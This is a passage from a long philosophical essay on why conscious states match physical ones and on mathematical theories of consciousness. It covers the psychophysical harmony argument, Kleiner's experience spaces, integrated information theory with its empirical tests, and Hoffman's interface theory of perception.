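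Integrated information theory offers an exact rule for where minds begin, and a later section examines it.

Goff points out that some of these answers are testable in principle. If a new mind brings new causal powers, as some believers in emergence say, a system with a mind should sometimes behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts. If a large mind is nothing over and above small ones, it will make no such difference to behaviour. In that case, observation could never show that the stone *lacks* a mind, and philosophers would have to choose between these rules by their simplicity.

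## Why pain goes with injury: the matching of conscious to physical states

Even if one of these theories can explain how a person comes to have a single mind, it must also explain why that mind's experiences fit what happens to the body and what it does so well. The woman with the burnt hand feels pain and pulls her hand away. If conscious and physical states are separable, she could have pulled it away while feeling calm, or even delighted. Yet people mostly avoid what hurts and seek what feels good, and when they say that something hurts, they are usually right.

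### James's evolutionary argument

William James discussed the match between conscious and physical states in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and again in 1890, to argue against epiphenomenalism. On that view, he wrote, a feeling can no more affect the body than a shadow can affect the traveller it accompanies.

James noticed that burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating and resting are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this pattern if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating might hold its head under water and die. If feelings have no effects, an animal that loved being burnt could survive just as well as one that hated it, as long as its body still moved away from fires.

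*The Parallel Principle* (2001) gives a simple model of why pain goes with injury. A fish touches a harmful probe and can either stay or withdraw. A mutation attaches pain to one of these responses, and the model assumes that pain makes a response less likely. Fish that find contact painful withdraw and survive, while those that find withdrawal painful stay and die, so over time pain comes to go with danger.

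In 1982, Frank Jackson answered the evolutionary argument by arguing that evolution also produces useless by-products. A polar bear's coat is heavy because warm coats are heavy, though the weight doesn't help the bear. Pain might likewise be a by-product of the brain states that make animals run from fire.

Klein (2019) argues in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* that James could recognise evolutionary by-products. James thought extreme fear of heights was one, because people vary greatly in it and it does more harm than good. By contrast, almost everyone finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and the many kinds of bodily pain form a stable pattern across cultures. Biologists treat such complexity as a sign of selection. For example, they suspected that the pecten, an intricate structure in birds' eyes, had a function before they knew what that function was.

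But a by-product can be complex because its source is, as an intricate gate casts an intricate shadow. If selection gave brain states a complex pattern, and laws link feelings to brain states in an orderly way, the feelings will have a complex pattern too. Klein's evidence therefore doesn't show that feelings have effects.

James's own explanation also has a gap. As Mørch explains, critics such as Joseph Corabi point out that the explanation needs pain to cause avoidance in particular, not just to have some effect. If pleasure had made the fish less likely to repeat a response, selection would have attached pleasure to danger. Corabi sets out his case in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014). *James's Evolutionary Argument* (Robinson, 2014) defends James against Corabi and calls James's argument formidable, although Robinson does not accept its conclusion.

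### The argument from psychophysical harmony

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett use the match between experience and behaviour as evidence for God. They discuss two kinds of match.

Normative harmony means that experiences give people reasons for what their bodies then do. Pain gives the woman a reason to let go of the pan, and she does. Seeing a ball gives her a reason to think something round is there, and her hand curves to grasp it.

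Semantic harmony means that people's judgements about their own experiences tend to be true. For example, people say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does. Some of this harmony is unsurprising, because experiences help determine what our words mean. If ripe tomatoes gave someone the experience we call green, their word "red" would probably refer to that experience. But if every brain state came with the same experience of a buzzing noise, people's judgements about which colours look alike would be false.

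Cutter and Crummett argue that a common cause in the brain would not explain why conscious states match physical ones. A single mechanism could easily make a machine crunch whenever it prints "HIGH" and hum whenever it prints "RISING". If the machine instead made a high sound when it printed "HIGH" and a rising one when it printed "RISING", a common cause would explain why the words and sounds occur together, but not why the words describe the sounds.

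Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experiences match behaviour and judgements in these apt ways.
2. If nothing directs the world towards what is good, such a match is very unlikely.
3. If God exists, the match is much more likely, because it allows people to act for good reasons and to know their own minds.
4. The existence of God is not extremely improbable to begin with.

Therefore, the match is strong evidence for God. They add that it may equally support other views on which the universe has a purpose.

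One could reject the second premise by saying that pain is bad only because it makes people avoid things, which would make the match automatic. Cutter and Crummett reply that a mind with exactly the experience of a torture victim, but no body to move, would still be in a bad state. This should persuade anyone who thinks that the grid's bodiless mind in pain is possible, but many functionalists would say that it isn't.

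### How surprising is the match?

Suppose there are ten kinds of experience, such as pain, thirst and relief, and ten bodily functions, such as withdrawing from damage, drinking and resting. If each function goes with a different experience, the first can go with any of ten, the next with any of the remaining nine, and so on. There are therefore 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to pair them. We cannot infer from this count alone that the actual pairing had a chance of one in 3,628,800, because the pairings may not be equally likely.

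The match between pain and injury would be a surprising coincidence only if all pairings of conscious and physical states were equally likely. A new pack of cards usually comes in order, although 52 cards have about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. This isn't surprising, because the manufacturer doesn't pick an order at random.

The answer also depends on what counts as apt. Suppose five of the experiences are pleasant and five unpleasant, and five of the functions involve pursuit and five avoidance. If a pairing is apt whenever it matches pleasant experiences with pursuit and unpleasant ones with avoidance, there are 5! × 5! = 14,400 apt pairings.

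| What counts as apt | Apt pairings | Possible pairings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pleasure and one pain, each with the right kind of function | 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Ten experiences, each with the right kind of function | 14,400 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 252 |
| The same, but functions may share an experience | 9,765,625 | 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Ten experiences, each with its own particular function | 1 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

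Mørch considers the possible matches only in broad terms. Pain and pleasure could have been swapped, or either could have gone with something neutral, so she puts the chance of a different match above one half, and perhaps far above it.

Besides counting pairings, Cutter and Crummett assume that, before we look at the world, we should not give apt pairings much more probability than inapt ones that are just as simple and specific. They add that the simplest laws, such as one pairing every physical state with the same buzzing noise, would be inapt.

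But simplicity can also reduce the improbability. A single rule, "whatever a creature avoids is unpleasant, and whatever it pursues is pleasant", would make all ten experiences apt, though the opposite rule is just as short. Someone who expects simple laws should therefore compare a few such rules rather than millions of separate lists.

This makes a large difference to the argument. In Cutter and Crummett's illustration, theism starts out a tenth as probable as atheism, and the match is 50 times as likely if God exists. Multiplying 1/10 by 50 gives 5, so theism ends up five times as probable as atheism. But if the match had a one-in-two chance without God, it could be at most twice as likely with God, and theism would be no more than a fifth as probable as atheism.

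### What each theory has to add

To explain why pain goes with injury, dualists need the laws connecting mind and body to be fortunate ones. Epiphenomenalists need a law that happens to attach pain to the brain state that makes people let go of hot pans. Interactionists need a law that makes pain cause letting go, when a different law could have made pleasure do so. Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, considers a basic law under which an experience causes whatever response it gives the person most reason to make. This would directly match experiences to fitting responses, but it conflicts with causal closure if experiences make a difference that physical causes do not. It would also leave open why this law holds rather than another.

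Physicalists can say that the match between pain and avoiding damage could not have failed. If pain just is a state that makes creatures avoid damage, no law has to connect the two. Cutter and Crummett accept that this identity would explain the match, but they object that physicalism implies only that pain is *some* physical or functional state. Someone who didn't yet know which one might have expected pain to be a state that makes people seek more of its cause. Even a necessary truth can be uncertain. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance, although the digit could not have been different.

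But if physicalism is true, the pairing is a necessary identity that God could not have chosen either, so it is not obvious how the match could be evidence for God. Cutter and Crummett answer with an example. Suppose you believe that the boulders on an island are too heavy for anyone to move. If you found them in a neat circle, you should start to doubt that belief. In the same way, they think, the match should make physicalists doubt that the pairing is necessary.

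This reply works only if reasoning alone can't connect pain with avoidance. Type-A physicalists think it can, because a state that made people seek it out for its own sake would not count as pain. Physicalists who accept that zombies are conceivable have a harder problem, but the match should change their minds only if they already thought it reasonably likely that somebody could have arranged it.

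Russellian monists face a similar problem if they accept the contingency thesis, which allows different quiddities to fill the same physical roles. Adam Pautz, whom Cutter and Crummett quote, asks why we won the "experiential lottery", since other quiddities might have given everyone dull grey experiences without changing anyone's behaviour. The Russellian monist's best answer is that feelings have their powers essentially. On Mørch's phenomenal powers view, feelings produce their effects because of how they feel, so pain could not have made people pursue it. Natural selection can then explain the match between feelings and physical states, as James wanted, because a creature that found eating painful would try not to eat.

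Mørch argues that her principle explains the match better than a special law about pain, because it covers all feelings and doesn't mention avoidance. Cutter and Crummett reply that it covers only what people *try* to do. Pain's physical effect could still conceivably be to put out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch could answer that if trying has any effect on the brain, selection can favour nerves that turn that effect into useful movement. That seems a good answer for pain, but it doesn't show that judgements about colours would be true.

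Other monists also have to add something to explain why pain goes with injury. Spinoza's matching principle alone does not determine which feeling goes with a burn. If a neutral monist agrees with Mach that we discover by observation how sensations depend on nerves, the match again depends on fortunate laws.

### Does panpsychism help?

Saad thinks panpsychists have an advantage because they can make the match less puzzling, even without explaining it. If particles, stones or planets have experiences, most of those experiences presumably give no reason for anything these things go on to do. The well-matched experiences of people and animals would be rare exceptions. Saad compares this to a lottery, where one person's win is less puzzling if many people bought tickets and nearly all of them lost. Those who think that nearly all conscious things are living organisms can't say the same, because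 most of the minds they recognise are well matched.

But other people's tickets only made it more likely that somebody would win, not that Winslow would. Likewise, the experiences of stones don't seem to make it any more likely that human pain would go with injury. Saad replies that we know Winslow's chances did not depend on the number of tickets because we know how lotteries work, but we have no such knowledge of how nature distributes experiences. This is true, but it only leaves open the possibility that mismatched experiences in stones make well-matched ones in people more likely. Panpsychists would need a reason to think that they do.

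### Does idealism help?

Idealists can't explain why pain goes with injury simply by saying that everything is mental. A mental world might contain only disconnected flashes of colour, or people who felt pleasure when burned but still screamed and ran away.

Berkeley can say that God attached pain to burns for our good. Pelczar and Yetter-Chappell leave God out, and both allow that the same burnt hand could have been accompanied by calm. So, much as dualists do, they need laws or potentials that happen to pair pain with injury. For Kastrup, the woman's body is how her mind looks from outside. He could say that pain makes her mind try to end the pain, and that this effort looks like a hand letting go. But he would then be relying on something like Mørch's claim about the powers of feelings, and he would still have to explain why minds like hers separated from the universal mind.

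### Can evolution explain the match?

Natural selection explains why people have a brain state that detects burns and makes them let go. Cutter and Crummett accept this but point out that selection acts on creatures and cannot change the laws that link brain states to feelings. On their view, evolutionary explanations of pain assume those laws.

*Qualia & Natural Selection* (Williams, 2025) models how far selection on bodies could shape feelings. Its "fidelity" scale, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the variation in a feeling depends on a physical trait. If the rest of the variation is unrelated to reproductive success, the correlation between the feeling and success can't exceed the fidelity. If random changes between generations are large in comparison, feelings drift while bodies continue to adapt.

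Williams also derives a tighter limit by multiplying the fidelity by the correlation between the physical trait and success. This limit can fail when the relationships are curved. Suppose animals do best, and are most comfortable, at a middling body temperature. Comfort could then track success perfectly, although temperature might have no overall correlation with success, because being too cold is as bad as being too hot.

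The model takes the link between brain states and feelings as given, and that link could be perfectly reliable yet pair injuries with the wrong feelings. If burns always came with delight, the fidelity would be 1, and selection would produce creatures that felt delight as they fled from fire. Evolution can therefore explain why feelings go reliably with physical states. But it can explain why they suit those states, as pain suits injury, only if pain by its nature tends to cause avoidance, or if physicalists are right that pain is the state that causes avoidance.

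*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) defends the idea that feelings have effects. It argues that the close correlation between brain states and experiences is no evidence against this idea, because we would see the same correlation either way. This is a fair reply to people who infer from brain scans that experience does nothing, but it is not evidence that experience does something. Kent's credence that new physical laws connected with consciousness will be discovered is 0.2. He accepts James's argument, but says he is still struggling even to sketch a model in which the effects of feelings explain why they seem so well adapted.

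### Can God explain the match?

Some philosophers explain why the constants of physics allow life by supposing that there are many universes and that living things can observe only the ones that allow life. Cutter and Crummett, and also Mørch, argue that this explanation does not work for the match between feelings and behaviour, because people whose pleasure and pain were swapped would still exist as observers.

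Cutter and Crummett conclude that a God who values rational agents better explains why conscious and physical states match. Békefi (2025), in *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments*, treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation that weighs philosophical advantages and disadvantages, and argues that it doesn't depend on free will. Safizadeh and Mohammadi-Rezaei (2026), in *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument*, claim that it can establish its conclusion with logical certainty. They would have to rule out every other explanation, including the view that feelings have their powers essentially. Disputes over physicalism and prior probability also make certainty very hard to defend.

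Pautz objects that people could equally infer a God who loves cheese from the amount of cheese on earth, or one who loves suffering from the amount of suffering. Cutter and Crummett have a reasonable answer to the cheese comparison. An all-knowing God would know what there is reason to do, and there is reason to produce valuable things in general, but no similar reason to care only about cheese.

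Suffering is harder to explain if God chose which feelings go with which brain states. God could have made injuries unpleasant enough to protect us without making them agonising. Someone trapped in a fire gains nothing from extreme pain, because they can't move away. Saad adds that if only living things are conscious, a designer who wanted well-matched experiences produced very few of them in a very large universe.

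Cutter and Crummett reply that the match may be strong enough evidence to outweigh the evidence from suffering. If it isn't, they suggest that their argument could still support a creator who is not perfectly good or not all-powerful. Extreme pain would fit better with a creator who is not perfectly good, but the less the creator cares about people, the less reason there is to expect people's experiences to match their behaviour.

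## Mathematical theories that map physical states to conscious states

Explaining why pain goes with injury first requires a rule for which feelings go with which physical states. Most philosophers only outline such a rule. Some researchers have tried to write it mathematically, so that anyone who knew a physical state exactly could in principle work out the accompanying experience.

### Experience as a space of labels

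Two people can look at a clear sky, call it blue and show similar brain activity, but they cannot check whether it looks the same to both of them. Kleiner (2019) starts from this problem in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* and uses "qualia" for the aspects of experience that researchers have no reasonable way of matching between people.

Kleiner assumes that people can recognise a quality they have experienced before, as when an artificial flavouring tastes just like a strawberry. He also assumes that they can compare the relations between qualities. Two people can agree that orange is more like red than like green, even if neither knows what orange is like for the other. Kleiner's experience space E is therefore a space of labels, which each person privately attaches to their own experiences in a way that preserves the relations they feel between them.

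There may be several ways to assign the labels. A reshuffling of the labels that leaves every relation unchanged is a symmetry of the space. According to Kleiner, people can communicate only what stays the same under all the symmetries.

### Four hues on a circle

Suppose people could see only four hues, which lie on a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. The further apart two hues are on the circle, the less alike they look.

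Four labels can be reshuffled in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If the hues are equally spaced, a reshuffling preserves the relations between them as long as opposite hues stay opposite. The label "red" can go in any of four places, "green" must go opposite it, and "yellow" can go in either of the two remaining places, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 symmetries. One of these changes nothing. Someone whose hues differed from other people's in one of the other seven ways would agree with everyone about which hues looked alike. Nobody else could detect the difference, because people could tell one another only whether two hues were neighbours or opposites.

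The other 16 reshufflings would be detectable from which colors a person says look alike. Someone for whom only red and yellow changed places would say that a tomato looks more like grass than a lemon does.

Now suppose the hues are unevenly spaced, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 150° and blue at 260°. The six pairs are 60°, 90°, 100°, 110°, 150° and 160° apart. Since no two distances are equal, every reshuffling of the hues changes at least one distance, and the only symmetry is the one that leaves every hue in place. People could then identify red to one another by its position, as the hue 60° from one hue and 100° from another.

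Real colours form a three-dimensional space, and colour scientists must measure its distances to find out how symmetrical it is. Even a space without symmetries would not prove that people share experiences. Kleiner's colour example assumes that everyone has the same set of possible colour experiences. Someone with a different set arranged at the same distances would give the same answers. This is close to Newman's problem, because knowing a structure does not tell us what has that structure.

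### Linking the two spaces

Kleiner argues that a scientific theory of consciousness must combine the physicist's state space, P, with one copy of the space of experiences, E, for each person. The theory's laws determine which combined histories can occur. The nine-cell grid is a small version of this combined space, with three states from each space and no time.

These laws must keep their form when people relabel their experiences, just as the equations of general relativity keep theirs when physicists change coordinates. Kleiner allows the relabelling to come with a matching change in the physical states. For example, a theory could pair four hues, equally spaced around a circle, with four brain states arranged the same way, and it would stay the same if both circles were rotated together. The theory can therefore refer to individual hues, but unless hues themselves made some physical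 difference, nobody could distinguish it from a theory in which only the hues were rotated.

The framework does not favour any form of monism. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* points out that a physicalist theory must still describe how experience changes over time, and an idealist theory must explain why the outside world appears as it does. Both therefore need a rule connecting E and P.

### Matching colours without colour names

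Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared people's colour experiences without the usual assumption that the same light produces the same experience in everyone. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people online, and asked them to rate how different the two colours in each pair looked. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs of 93 colours (counting each colour paired with itself), so the researchers pooled the answers of randomly chosen groups of 128 people.

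They turned each group's ratings into a cloud of 93 points, with colours that looked alike close together. A computer program then matched one cloud to another using only the distances within each. Someone could match the towns on two unlabelled maps of a country in the same way. The researchers checked whether the matched points stood for the same colours only after the matching was done. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

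| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In one comparison, the ratings of a typical group and a colour-blind group correlated at 0.66, yet the program could not match them, probably because reds and greens look similar to colour-blind people.

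The results are good evidence that groups of people with typical vision arrange colours in the same way. They provide little evidence about individuals, because each person would have to rate more than 4,000 pairs. Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for sharing experiences. The same method matches people's colour ratings with those of large language models, and the researchers do not conclude that the models see colours. The method does not match everything, since *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* reports a success rate of only 4.3% between people and a standard system of colour coordinates.

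Colour similarity ratings may not isolate experience. *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (Bosten and Franklin, 2025) criticises a related study of children, partly because models of early colour signals in the visual system already account well for such ratings.

No experiment of this kind could detect the inverted experience in the grid. A physical duplicate of the woman with the burnt hand would press the same buttons as she does, even if the duplicate saw different colours or was a zombie. The colour studies compare different people and can reveal a difference in experience only if it affects what people say.

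Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, use symmetry to explain why the senses differ. When a picture of a cat moves to the right, the activity it causes in early visual areas shifts correspondingly. They propose that each sense has its own set of such transformations, with hue forming a circle and pitch a line. They predict that people with similar senses will share this part of the structure, while learning shapes how people relate one kind of thing to another. But they assume that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of brain activity, so their theory can't be used to determine whether the two structures could have differed.

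### From a small network to an experience

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, proposes a specific rule for mapping physical states to conscious states. It starts with six claims about every experience, summarised in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (Phillips and Tsuchiya, 2024). Tononi translates each claim into a requirement on a physical system.

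| Every experience | So its physical basis must |
|---|---|
| exists | make and undergo differences |
| exists for itself | affect itself |
| is this particular one | specify a particular cause and effect |
| is one whole | lose something however we divide it |
| has definite limits | have more integrated information than any overlapping system |
| has a structure | have parts whose causes and effects fit together |

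Suppose units A and B are each on or off, and at every time step each copies the other's previous state. A is now on and B is off. The calculation below simplifies the published formulas but follows the same steps.

1. At the next step, A will be off and B on. Without knowing the present state, we would think all four next states equally likely, so the present state supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It also fixes the previous state, which was A off and B on.
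2. Now cut the link from A to B and let a coin toss decide what B does. The probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. Cutting the other link does the same damage, so the pair is integrated. If each unit had copied only itself, the present state would still supply 2 bits, but dividing A from B would lose nothing.
3. Compare the pair with overlapping systems. A has no direct effect on itself, so A alone scores zero, and the pair wins.
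4. List what each part specifies. That A is on implies that B was on and will be on. That B is off implies that A was off and will be off. In larger networks, some of these causes and effects overlap, which relates the parts to one another.

Φ ("phi") measures how much integrated information a system has, calculated using the division of the system that does the least damage. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a system that has more integrated information than any system overlapping it. Φ gives the amount of consciousness, and the structure gives its quality. For example, Tononi and Andrew Haun derive the experience of a wide night sky from a grid of units whose overlapping causes and effects correspond to spots that touch, merge and contain one another.

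Ten units have 1,023 subsets to examine, so nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. Phillips and Tsuchiya note that the philosopher Tim Bayne argues that the axioms Tononi starts from either aren't genuine axioms or do too little to constrain a theory. The zombie argument applies too, because we seem able to conceive of two units that copy each other and feel nothing.

### What exists for itself

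In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) call their approach "consciousness-first", rejecting the view that matter comes first and produces experience. They hold that each of us knows directly that experience exists, but infers that rocks and stars exist from the way they reliably affect other things and are affected themselves. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi et al., 2022) uses "intrinsic" to mean "for itself". On this view, only a conscious being exists intrinsically, while a stone exists only from the point of view of something else.

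This sounds like idealism, but the calculation begins with units that switch on and off, and it is unclear what those units are if only experiences exist in the full sense. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* treats physical existence as an explanatory construct that conscious observers assess, which brings the theory close to phenomenalism. Tononi then also needs to explain why observers' findings are so orderly.

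### The same behaviour with a different experience

The pair in the example keeps alternating, so A is on, then off, then on again. A row of 100 cells that start alternately on and off can produce the same sequence for 100 steps. At each step, every cell passes its state to the next cell, and the last cell is the output. But each cell affects only cells further along the row, so cutting every link in the backward direction would change nothing. The row as a whole therefore has no integrated information.

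On Tononi's theory, the pair therefore has a minimal experience that the row lacks. By the same reasoning, a machine could say "it hurts" whenever the woman would and feel nothing. This makes the theory hard to test, because people's reports are the main evidence about what they feel, and the machine's reports would match the woman's.

### An exact boundary for minds

The requirement of definite limits determines exactly where minds begin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's brain has a Φ of 50, her neighbour's has 45, and the two brains together have 2. There are then two minds and no joint one. If surgeons joined the brains with more and more nerve fibres, the joint figure might eventually exceed 50, and one mind would replace the two. Cutting the fibres between a person's hemispheres would turn one mind into two, and the change could happen with a single cut. The theory therefore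 implies a sharp threshold, but it does supply the rule that panpsychists lacked.

In The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that anything with a non-zero maximum of integrated information has an experience. If a stone's atoms have higher integrated information than the whole stone, the stone has no mind of its own, but the atoms may have very simple ones.

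### Carbon and silicon brains

In *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Mørch argues that Russellian panpsychism conflicts with the 2014 version of Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). If the two were compatible, Russellian panpsychists might hope to use Φ, IIT's measure of integrated information, to determine when tiny minds make up a larger one.

Tononi uses Φ to determine the scale at which we should describe a system. In a brain, Φ may be highest when we treat whole neurons as the units and milliseconds as the steps. If so, smaller details make no difference to the experience. If someone replaced the woman's neurons with silicon devices that worked just as the neurons did, she would feel exactly the same.

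Russellian panpsychists think that experiences and the laws of nature together determine how physical things behave. Carbon and silicon behave differently at small scales, so under the same laws the two brains must contain different experiences. But under Tononi's rule the two women have the same experiences. The difference can't be in the atoms either, because atoms inside a conscious brain have no experiences. Mørch calls this the coarse-graining problem.

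Dropping either of Tononi's rules would be costly. If overlapping minds could exist, there would be a mind for almost every combination of neurons. If only the smallest scale counted, individual molecules might score higher than the brain, which would then have no mind. Mørch suggests two less drastic repairs:

- **Allow one mind per scale.** Atoms could then have experiences while the brain has its own. But a uniform patch of green in the woman's experience might consist of tiny experiences that weren't green, so it would not be as it appears.
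- **Let small-scale differences affect the qualities of experience but not its structure.** The silicon woman would see colours we can't imagine, with the same similarities between them, and her pains would feel different but equally bad.

Kawakita's method could never detect the altered colours in the second repair. This repair makes the link between structure and quality mysterious, but Mørch thinks that may be preferable to the first repair's problem about appearance.

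She also separates the claim that consciousness goes with the highest Φ from the claim that this follows from axioms about experience. Experiments could in principle support the first claim, and a dualist could accept it as a psychophysical law. So the mathematics does not establish idealism, even though Tononi combines the two.

### A test in 256 people

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested Tononi's theory against its best-known rival, global workspace theory. Global workspace theorists hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Tononi and his colleagues expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas at the back of the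 brain.

Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and neutral teams ran the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners in 120 people, magnetic sensors in 102 and electrodes inside the skull in 34.

| What they tested | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
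|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries information about the image | the back carried its category and orientation, and adding the front did not help | the front carried its category but almost nothing about its orientation |
| What happens while the image lasts | some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second | the front responded when the image appeared, but not as predicted when it disappeared |
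| Which areas act together | the predicted lasting synchrony at the back was absent | the main measure found no link at the predicted time, but a second measure did |

Lasting activity appeared at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain. The missing synchrony was the most serious failure for Tononi's theory, because he holds that connections within the network determine consciousness. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, and notes that the researchers declined to pick a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice.

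The experiment tested where and when brain activity accompanies experience, but did not measure Φ. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could keep it while changing their claims about the brain. Identity theorists, double-aspect theorists and dualists could all accept the results, as they could with Fechner's law. They could also have accepted lasting synchrony if the experiment had found it.

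### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman starts with experiences and tries to derive physics from them, rather than starting with networks and looking for experience.

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue or rectangular. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits. He thinks apples, neurons, and space and time themselves are also icons. One of his examples is an Australian beetle whose males relied on a simple cue to find females, rather than an accurate picture of them, and so tried to mate with discarded beer bottles that were brown, shiny and dimpled like the females.

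### Fitness against truth

Hoffman, the mathematician Chetan Prakash and several colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that compares two kinds of creature that see signals from the world and choose where to go. The "truth" creature works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal and picks the signal whose probable state would be best for it. The "fitness" creature responds only to the average benefit that goes with each signal.

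Suppose a creature does best with 50 units of salt, and its benefit is 10 minus a fifth of the distance from 50.

| Signal | Possible amounts of salt | Most probable amount and its benefit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 (40%), 0 (30%), 100 (30%) | 50, benefit 10 | 4 |
| Green | 30 (40%), 40 (30%), 60 (30%) | 30, benefit 6 | 7.2 |

The truth creature picks red and gets 4 on average. The fitness creature picks green and gets 7.2.

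According to the theorem, if a creature can receive *n* different signals, the fitness strategy beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is about 78% for 10 signals and 98% for 100. Hoffman concludes that evolution almost certainly did not give us accurate perceptions.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that all possible ways of assigning benefits to states of the world are equally likely. In nature, benefits usually follow the structure of the world. For example, falling from a slightly higher cliff is usually slightly worse. A creature that uses the same perceptions for eating, fleeing and finding its way may therefore do better if they are accurate. In 2022, the psychologist Marlene Berke and colleagues simulated creatures with many changing goals and found that selection favoured accurate perception.

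The other assumption is that the truth creature keeps only its single best guess. In the salt example, a creature that remembered all the probabilities for both signals could calculate the averages and pick green. It would perceive the world more accurately than either competitor and do as well as the fitness creature. Hoffman could answer that so much calculation uses energy, but the theorem does not account for that energy use.

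### Does the argument undermine itself?

Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, animals and genes. Critics object that if these are only icons, Hoffman cannot justifiably use evolution to show that perception is unreliable.

Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract process of variation, inheritance and selection, which evolutionary game theorists can study without assuming that DNA or animals exist as we see them. He adds that a good theory can reveal its own limits, as general relativity does when it predicts singularities. He also points out that the theorem concerns perception, not logic or mathematics.

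The reply partly succeeds. Someone can fairly argue against the assumption that the world is roughly as biologists describe it by showing that, if it were, our perceptions would probably be inaccurate. But this argument would also remove our reason to think that selection shaped our perceptions, because that reason came from the fossils and genes. It also doesn't support any particular view of what lies behind the icons. A physicalist could accept the interface and say that unfamiliar matter lies behind it.

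### Conscious agents

Hoffman has a separate theory, conscious realism, about what lies behind the icons. It describes conscious agents, each with a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions and three probabilistic maps. The maps specify the chance of each experience given the state of the world, of each action given the experience, and of each change in the world given the action. For each agent, the world consists of the other agents.

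Suppose that when the woman is in pain, she lets go of the pan with probability 0.9 and holds on with probability 0.1. If she lets go, her chance of pain at the next step is 0.1, and if she holds on, it is 0.8. Multiplying the maps gives the probability that she is still in pain at the next step, which is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.17.

A thermostat that switches off a heater nine times out of ten when a room is hot has the same kind of map as one of Hoffman's agents. The mathematics doesn't distinguish experiences from temperature readings, so Hoffman has to add that an agent's states are felt. He and his colleagues have shown that two interacting agents also satisfy the definition of a single agent, but this explains only how the maps combine, so the combination problem remains.

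*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* distinguishes theories that extend physics, such as Tononi's, from theories meant to derive physics, such as Hoffman's. In 2014, Hoffman and Prakash reported that the long-run behaviour of a pair of agents has the same mathematical form as the wave function of a free particle. In 2023, they and Robert Prentner linked networks of agents to "decorated permutations", which are reorderings of a list with extra marks on items that stay in place. Physicists use these permutations to classify how particles scatter in a simplified theory that does not describe our world.

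Neither result gives the mass of an electron or any other measured quantity. Many unrelated processes share a mathematical form, as survey answers and quantum measurements do in Atmanspacher's comparison. Deriving known physics from agents would be impressive but would not show that the agents are conscious, for the same reason as with the thermostat. The mathematics is therefore compatible with idealism but does not favour it.

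### The three theories on the grid

The answers for Hoffman are inferences, since the zombie cases concern bodies and he thinks bodies are icons.

| | Experience spaces | Integrated information theory | Conscious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured body with no experience | depends on the laws we add | impossible if the body has the same causal powers | not clearly excluded for the woman herself |
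| Injured body with calm | depends on the laws we add | impossible if the body has the same causal powers | not clearly excluded |
| Pain with no body | depends on the laws we add | impossible, since an experience is a causal structure | possible |
| Does every physical state come with a conscious state? | left open | no | no, though agents lie behind every physical thing |
| Does every possible conscious state have a physical state that goes with it? | left open | yes | no |

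Hoffman's map from the world to experience can take several states of the world to the same experience. A perfect scan of the woman's body might therefore look the same whether the agent behind the body was in pain or calm. There would still be agents of some kind behind the body, as there would be behind a stone.

Whether Tononi is right that the injured body must be in pain depends on what counts as the same physical state. A cause–effect structure includes what the units *would* do in states they are not in, and that depends on the laws of nature. In a world with different laws, a body with every particle arranged exactly as in the woman's might have neurons that affect one another differently, so it might have a different experience or none. If a physical state is only an arrangement of matter and fields, the same physical state can occur with different conscious states, even on a theory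 that identifies experiences with causal structures. If a physical copy must also obey the same laws, the injured body must be in pain.
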